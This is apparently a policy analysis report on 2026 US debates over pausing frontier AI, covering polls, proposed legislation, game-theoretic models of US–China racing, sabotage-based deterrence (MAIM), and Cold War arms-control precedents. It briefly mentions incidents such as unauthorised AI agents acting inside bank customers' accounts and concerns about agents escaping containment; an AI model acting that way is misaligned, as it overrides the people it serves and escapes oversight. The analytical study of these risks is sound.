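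Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill combines this temporary halt with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

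Casar also wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", but his bill would take effect at home whether or not China signed one. He would begin with the American halt to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and because he, like Kokotajlo, thinks Chinese models depend on American ones. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, objected to limiting American companies in the hope that China would respond.

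Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Just afterwards, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that she holds no committee leadership position. Democratic majorities would make it easier to hold hearings and votes on a bill containing these measures, but Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers.

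The election was a poor test of support for slowing AI. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) reports that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so those who opposed a data centre nearby may have had no objection to the same company building it in another state.

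### What the public wanted

In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the results of an AP-NORC poll of American adults. 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China.

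CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The most common preference was to slow AI development, and very few people wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. CBS found that views didn't closely follow party, which is hard to reconcile with the party gap in the AP-NORC poll, though the two surveys asked different questions.

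A third result is more dramatic but less reliable. Casar told an interviewer that about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it, citing the progressive think tank Data for Progress (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)). He was promoting a bill to impose such a ban. The responses could also depend heavily on how the pollster defined superintelligence, since few people will defend an AI after being told it is impossible to control.

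Older polls help show how mentioning China in a question affects the answers. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, commissioned the surveys in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the broadcaster's own December 2025 survey.

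| Poll | Sample | Cautious choice | Faster choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, 2023 | 1,001 Americans | Slow AI down: 72% | Speed it up: 8% |
| TIME, 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |

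Respondents preferred caution by a wide margin, even when the faster choice included an appeal to beat China. But almost anyone can support developing AI "carefully", including people who would oppose a limit on American compute. In the 2024 survey, the cautious choice even let the United States keep its advantage and use it to restrain everyone else.

The CBS result suggests that many people want a slower race that America still wins. That might be possible if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. A better poll would randomly split respondents into three groups and measure support for slowing AI in the first, for slowing it even if China doesn't in the second, and for slowing it under a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres in the third. None of these surveys did this. They show that the public favours domestic restrictions, but give very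 little evidence of whether it would support an international agreement.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Frightening incidents, rising AI capability, commercial interest and electoral pressure could each explain part of the change. The effects of the incidents and of rising capability are hard to separate because both came in the same summer, and Amodei cites both.

Rising capability seems to have mattered more to the employees than the safety incidents did. Their letter came out two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but in it they discussed automated AI research and didn't ask for better containment of agents under test. Anthropic cited its own June research on AI that improves itself when it endorsed the letter, and said that no safety incident had caused its November delay. The incidents seem to have had more influence on OpenAI's August pause and on the state lawmakers.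 They may also explain why Amodei, who in July supported tools for a possible slowdown, demanded an actual one in September, although by then he had also seen two more months of rapid progress.

Drafts of the July letter from before the attack, and a record of when each person signed, would help show whether support for pacing came from AI's growing capability or from the incidents. A long period without serious incidents would be another test. If support held up while AI kept improving, capability would be the better explanation. If support faded, the incidents were probably the main cause.

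Public opinion fits neither explanation well. Most people wanted to slow AI in 2023, when the models were far weaker and nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened. Fox found 63% extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, but that increase also came before the July incidents.

A commercial explanation, more awkward for the companies, is that a limit on progress can protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Sacks argued that the companies could slow down without asking permission if they really wanted to. Other critics suspected them of trying to block smaller competitors and open models.

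Some of the evidence supports their view. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories, and Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. However, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei even though their companies also trailed. Self-selection could also explain Anthropic's high share, since Amodei says that many people join the company for its safety practices. Coxon is a stronger counterexample. NDTV reported that he resigned before his equity vested, which suggests that he wasn't protecting the value of his shares.

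The simplest version of the charge is that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing. Alberto mentions this among several readings in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, then sets it aside. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. If the appeal had been only a sales pitch, Amodei would have had little reason to repeat it 11 days after the listing and delay the company's most important model. This doesn't rule out the subtler version, that he believes what he says and also likes rules that suit a market leader.

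The companies' lobbying over the text of a law would be better evidence of their motives than their essays. The FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, so it would burden the leaders most. The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI want to crush small competitors becomes weaker if they accept such thresholds, and stronger if they press for lower ones or for special burdens on open models. Whether either company still supports pacing after it falls behind would be even better evidence.

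Electoral pressure explains the least of this support so far. Most Americans thought neither party was better at handling AI, so a candidate had no obvious advantage to defend. Sanders and Casar did introduce their bill about six weeks before the midterms. Roy (2026) notes in *It's a Brave New World* that Ansari demanded an immediate pause on 24 October, after a report of unauthorised AI agents inside bank customers' accounts. All three may have been anticipating what voters wanted, and Casar quotes polls.

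Pressure from voters may have had more influence on Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and during the autumn he became more open to guardrails, though he still opposed a slowdown. The new Congress will provide a clearer test. If electoral pressure matters, members from competitive districts should move towards restrictions faster than members with safe seats, even though both groups have read about the same incidents and models.

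## When does restraint pay for two rivals?

Pacing is better for a country if its rival also paces and if racing alone would be dangerous enough, or likely enough to be discovered, to cancel the benefit of getting ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can't predict what Washington and Beijing will do, because that depends on how much each government values winning and how dangerous it believes AI to be. But it can show which of those beliefs would have to change before an agreement made sense to both.

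### Racing and pacing as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or to pace. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A sole lead in AI is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Mutual pacing is worth 60 to each country. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. If only one country races, it always wins. But whenever either country races, there is a probability *c* of a catastrophe, such as loss of control over AI, which leaves both countries with −100.

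A country that races against a pacing rival gets 100 with probability 1 − c and −100 with probability c, for an average of 100 − 200c. The other results follow in the same way.

| What happens | Average result for the country | If c = 10% | If c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival paces | 100 − 200c | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 50 − 150c | 35 | 5 |
| It paces, the rival races | −100c | −10 | −30 |

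When the danger is 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 80 instead of 60 against a pacing rival, and 35 instead of −10 against a racing one. Both countries therefore race and get 35 each, although each would get 60 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and AI companies face the same problem when none of them will pause alone.

At 30%, the best reply to a pacing rival is to pace, because 60 is more than 40. The best reply to a racing rival is still to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, so whether the rivals pace depends on whether each trusts the other to do so. The game becomes a stag hunt once c passes 20%, where 100 − 200c equals 60. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum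 LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger, which is sensible because those estimates determine which game the rivals are playing.

Even in a stag hunt, both countries may race if each doubts that the other will pace. If a country thinks its rival will pace with probability q, then at c = 30% pacing yields 60q − 30(1 − q) and racing yields 40q + 5(1 − q), so pacing is better only if q is above about 64%. This threshold falls as the danger grows, to about 43% at c = 40%.

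The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Beijing puts the risk at 30% and Washington at 5%. Without some way to catch cheating, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing, knowing this, would race too, despite being more worried.

Confidence is fragile because of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. One country's attempts to protect itself can make another feel threatened, even if neither wants to attack, and the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. They are hard to tell apart in AI because the same data centre can serve customers, defend computer networks or train a more capable model. If Washington built more data centres to guard against Chinese cyberattacks, Beijing might conclude that the Americans were racing. At c = 30%, a fall in Beijing's confidence from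 70% to 60% would make racing its better choice.

A treaty doesn't automatically help, because a country may gain by breaking an agreement it was glad to sign. This is the commitment problem, which James Fearon, another political scientist, used in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars even though a settlement would have left both better off. At c = 10%, both countries would gladly sign a pacing agreement that gave each of them 60 instead of 35, but each could then get 80 by breaking it while the other complied. Even a sincere promise may not last. Suppose the countries sign when the danger is 30%, and two years of safety research then reduce it to 10%. The agreement has provided the time it was meant to provide, but each country now has a reason to cheat.

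### How detection and danger combine

Now suppose each country has a probability d of catching the other cheating before the cheat gains a decisive lead. If that happens, the victim starts racing too, and the cheat ends up in an even race worth 50 − 150c. Cheating is then worth 100 − 200c − d(50 − 50c) on average, and it stops being the better choice when d reaches (40 − 200c)/(50 − 50c).

| Perceived danger of racing | Chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying |
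|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 15% | 24% |
| 20% or more | 0% |

Fear of AI can therefore partly make up for weak verification, but a government that is not afraid would need very good checks. President Trump, who called warnings of catastrophe a hoax, seems to belong near the top of the table. The AI company employees who signed the July letter would probably place themselves further down.

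The replacement is only partial because verification, through inspections, could also reassure a country that its rival is pacing. Above 20%, a country no longer needs the threat of discovery to stop it from cheating, but it still needs that reassurance. A frightened government that couldn't see what its rival was doing might still race.

The exact thresholds depend on the invented payoffs. If mutual pacing were worth 80 instead of 60, pacing would become the best reply to a rival's pacing once the danger reached 10%. The example also leaves out three things that matter in practice. The United States is ahead, so the countries don't have equal chances. Governments answer to voters, companies and factions with interests of their own. And the countries choose repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time.

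### Knowing who is ahead and knowing who is cheating

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

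The model then finds the safety levels at which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams with μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk at full enmity (e = 1) | At half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
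| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

If a team knows nothing about either side's capability, it has an even chance of winning anyway, and whenever it would have won anyway, cutting safety only adds danger. But a team that knows a rival is just behind can see that slightly weaker precautions might decide the race. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions and still win, but close races raise the average risk. More competitors also increase the risk when all teams know each other's capability, and with five teams at full enmity it rises to 67%.

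However, when enmity is low and skill counts for little, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, but governments can hardly arrange that while companies publish test scores. On this reasoning, Kimi K3's strong results in July could have made developers in both countries less careful.

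In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes pacing harder. They study two profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a steady speed g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

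In this model, the danger of racing (λ) has two thresholds. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Firms that pace together give up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, and they can't sustain pacing if λ is below that amount. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α. If λ is above that amount, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Between the thresholds either outcome can last, as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races does only about 1.5% worse by slowing down than by racing at once, but that is enough to make it race.

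If each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, a firm can secretly run at full speed for the whole delay. If the delay is six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months' work before anyone notices. Provided that the danger has a ceiling below the upper threshold, pacing in the middle range can survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, as in the first step of Amodei's plan.

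The two results are compatible because the rivals have different options in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can only compete, so learning that the race is close makes them compete harder. In the later model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so seeing more lets them punish a rival that breaks away. A pacing agreement should therefore reveal as much as possible about whether each country is complying and as little as possible about who is ahead, although inspectors in a data centre would probably learn something about both.

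### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors may learn things that would help their government win a war. An arms race wastes money that both sides could save through a deal, and a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections. Fear of secret cheating therefore doesn't explain why deals are rare, so something must make states unwilling to allow inspections.

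In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would expect to be caught if it cheated, but not so much that the second would rather use the information to attack or win an arms race than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement can work. This is another commitment problem, but here it is the inspecting state that can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

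In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. States can also sometimes avoid inspections by limiting things that spies and satellites can count. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes, the Cold War, and the great powers between the world wars, and find the same trade-off in all three.

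Their criteria suggest that frontier AI would be difficult to control. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when the restricted activity is easy to hide, moves quickly or resembles civilian work, and it is riskier when the inspected sites contain other secrets. Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot see what the chips are doing, and the same building may hold a company's most valuable models and military work. Inspections would probably be more sensitive for China than for the United States, because the Chinese state controls the press and conceals more of its affairs.

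In the worked example, suppose that any inspection system with more than a 30% chance of catching a cheat would expose too many military secrets. If the countries put the danger from AI at 10%, they need a 44% chance of catching a cheat, so they can't agree. If they put it at 15%, they need only a 24% chance, which inspections can provide without exposing too much. Greater fear of AI could therefore make an agreement possible without better technology. Better technology could also make one possible, by confirming compliance while revealing less.

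In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. This would ease the security dilemma but wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

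### Why newer models disagree

Recent models of the AI race reach very different conclusions, mostly because they start from different assumptions about what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so slowing down can only make a country less secure, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma almost by definition. This may fairly describe how some officials think, but it is weak evidence that a government worried about losing control of AI would behave the same way.

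*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accounts for the risk of catastrophe and still finds that a greater shared loss doesn't deter racing. The worked example shows how this can happen. Against a rival that is certain to race, a country gets 50(1 − c) − 100c by racing and −100c by pacing. The loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the decision. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which players race although they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had started. At c = 40%, for example, an even race is worth −10, but pacing while the rival races is worth −40.

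The argument is correct if a government can't affect whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They also think people overestimate what the winner would gain. In the extreme case where each country copied the other, the choice would be between 60 for mutual pacing and 50 − 150c for an even race, so pacing would always be better. The United States can hardly assume that China would simply copy it, since Beijing also wants AI for reasons unrelated to American policy.

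*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption motivating a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers before anyone finished, in addition to the risk of losing control of the AI. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. This argument is persuasive if governments believe that superintelligence would be so powerful. An official who expects AI to bring only a moderate military advantage could reject both the argument for racing whatever the risk and the argument that racing is self-destructive.

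Several of these models include factors that the worked example left out. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. In their model, a racing state accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, while a cautious state accepts none. They call the cautious choice a moratorium, but two cautious states still reach superintelligence safely in their formulas, so the choice works more like pacing than a halt.

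The outcome depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. Take two equal rivals who think the winner takes everything and are fairly sure the technology is possible. According to the paper's formulas, mutual caution becomes stable once C is above about 1.6, but mutual racing stays stable until C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, caution depends on each rival trusting the other to hold back. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, makes caution easier.

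This changes when one state has a large lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers caution even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to cause a disaster. The trailing state still prefers to race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An American lead might therefore make it easier for Washington to slow down and harder to persuade Beijing to do the same.

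Fudenberg and Koh find a different problem with unequal leads. In their pacing equilibrium, the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader slows down and waits. If that applied to countries, the United States would have to give up its lead before both could pace. A treaty could try to freeze the gap instead, but China would have to accept staying behind permanently.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't cover the Trump administration's opposition to a slowdown in 2026. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the formulas, but it is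 reason to be careful with the paper's optimistic reading of politics. Root (2026) presents another model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and also finds that accumulating risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

Repeated choices can make cooperation easier. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts with a single choice between cautious and accelerated development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to develop it gets A, the other gets B, and both suffer a shared harm if either accelerates. A cautious country has a 50% chance of coming first against a cautious rival and a chance x against an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is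 greater than the shared harm. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and x is 20%, accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country 30 before subtracting the shared harm, so mutual caution is stable only if that harm is above 30.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose between caution and acceleration in every round until one of them develops AGI. Each could be cautious until the other accelerates, and then accelerate for good. This threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and if both countries do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to punish cheating. If Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI research is right, the countries have few rounds left. Each country must also be able to notice when the other accelerates.

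Domestic politics could make restraint more or less likely. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party has to win elections every few years, so it may reject a policy that would benefit the country later. But Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. None of the models described here includes a Congress that could reject a treaty or a president who could leave one, although either possibility would affect how much Beijing trusted an American promise.

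### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might also hold back without an agreement because they expect sabotage if they don't. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could escalate to bombing data centres.

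MAIM makes racing less attractive by adding a harsher punishment. In the worked example, a caught cheat ended up in an even race. If the rival instead destroys the project before it becomes dangerous, the cheat gets 0. At c = 10%, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction reaches 25%, compared with 44% for the milder punishment. If neither side fears a catastrophe, the thresholds are 40% and 80%. These numbers assume that the attack doesn't start a war.

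The threat of attacks on data centres can also support a treaty, and Fudenberg and Koh note that *AI 2040* outlines how it could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Without a treaty, MAIM is not a pacing agreement, because neither government has promised anything. If Washington alone could carry out the attacks, MAIM would be close to Plan B.

Governments would find it hard to know when to strike. A missile launch is visible, but a company can start automating its AI research without building anything new. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main source of danger and could lead to miscalculation. A government might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear which projects they consider threatening and how they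 would respond, and allow more transparency. That would help, but it brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because a rival could use a list of data centres drawn up for inspectors to choose targets.

Sabotage might also fail. A state could spread its computing across many sites, bury it or keep copies of its models elsewhere, and an attack on one centre might delay it by only a few months. A defender of MAIM can reply that delay is the purpose, and that large AI projects depend on power supplies and chips that are hard to hide or replace. This reply is plausible while frontier AI needs huge data centres, but becomes less so if better algorithms allow companies to do the same work with far fewer chips.

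The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not remove the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other. If he is right, the case for an attack is weaker, because bombing Chinese or American data centres would remain extremely dangerous and losing the AI race would be less disastrous than supporters of MAIM suppose. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend using cyberattacks before bombs and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But the victim could still retaliate, even if its data centres were remote.

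Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might still strike first. Mueller also notes that victims may be unable to identify who was behind a covert attack, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, this makes small acts of sabotage less risky for the attacker, so the threat to carry them out is more believable. But it also means that a government whose training run fails can't be sure whether it was attacked or had an accident, and may not know what it would have to stop doing to prevent another failure.

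## What brought rivals to agreement in earlier arms races?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons throughout the Cold War, usually while continuing to build them. Five of these negotiations are useful for judging whether Washington and Beijing might agree to pace AI. Talks on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in 1946. The other four produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), the ABM Treaty and SALT I (1972), the Biological Weapons Convention (also 1972), and the INF Treaty (1987).

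A crisis, equal strength, reliable verification and a new leader each helped at least once, but none was present in every agreement. All four agreements left out something that would have been hard to settle. This made agreement easier, but in three of them it also allowed the arms race to continue.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked a new UN commission of 12 countries to create an international agency that would control the raw materials and every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan of his own.

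The two governments disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Americans would reduce their arsenal in stages, taking each step only when another part of the control system was in place. The Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations began. Either order left one country exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors under Baruch's American plan while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko's Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that Moscow couldn't block punishment for a violation.

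In public, the Soviet Union was more open to inspection than the dispute over the Baruch Plan suggests. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the autumn of 1946. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved Molotov's suggestion that Moscow call for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where it had a veto.

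But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and nothing in the cables suggests that he meant to stop it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up the American ones. If Gromyko was right, better wording on inspections or the veto would not have saved the plan.

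The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Few people probably saw the vote as a success. A New York Herald Tribune report from that day, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, carried a headline saying that Gromyko would probably oppose the plan in the Security Council. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear weapons programs.

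### The Partial Test Ban, 1963

Public fear of fallout gave governments a reason to stop nuclear tests well before the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In late 1958 the three countries suspended testing and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

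Underground tests were the main difficulty. In the summer of 1958, a conference of scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, but only 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Because a small underground test could look like an earthquake, the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets wanted to be able to refuse them.

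By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty that exempted small underground nuclear tests. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing, and President Kennedy did the same within weeks.

The Cuban crisis of October 1962 made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in a nuclear test ban. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He offered two or three a year. An official history in the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) describes this as a political concession, because Moscow still maintained that it could detect tests without inspectors. It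 was also a smaller step than it seems, since the Soviets had usually accepted about three inspections until they withdrew the offer in late 1961.

The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year and later regarded eight to ten as enough to deter cheating. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the kind of fear that Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts.

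In the end the governments avoided the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were still allowed. The United States had proposed such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June helped to change Khrushchev's mind, and the three countries signed the treaty on 5 August.

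China gave both of them another reason to sign. Kennedy hoped that a ban would put pressure on Beijing to give up its nuclear programme. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, wanted to isolate it as a country that refused to cooperate. China and France ignored the treaty and later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included continued testing, and underground tests became routine. Some of these tests still released radioactive gas across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A similar AI agreement would ban the activities that each country can observe from outside the other and allow everything else to continue.

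### The ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972

In June 1967, President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson wanted talks on limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, considered ABM systems destabilising. If one country could stop most of the missiles its rival would fire in retaliation, the rival would feel unsafe and build more missiles.

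Kosygin was not persuaded. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records him saying that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He seems to have thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences. Johnson told him repeatedly that they wanted to limit both, but Kosygin then said the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. Johnson kept asking for a time and place for talks, but Kosygin gave him neither.

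Other Soviet officials may have been less sure. That August, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted to an American official that his government had debated the question at length, according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967). He also thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his case to Kosygin in front of so many people.

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Both governments could check compliance by photographing missile silos and radars from satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors.

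There are two plausible explanations for the Soviet change of mind. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes it mainly to learning. McNamara's argument for limiting defences had baffled Kosygin and his colleagues in 1967, because the military kept nuclear strategy to itself, but they accepted it by 1972. The other explanation is that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1967 and had roughly caught up by 1972. Documents from the National Security Archive (2021) support this explanation, because they show that neither superpower would accept inferiority. Both explanations are probably partly right, since even a government that understood McNamara's argument would have had little reason to accept a freeze while it was far behind.

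SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it, and restricted American work to defensive research. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single convention for chemical and biological weapons but later agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

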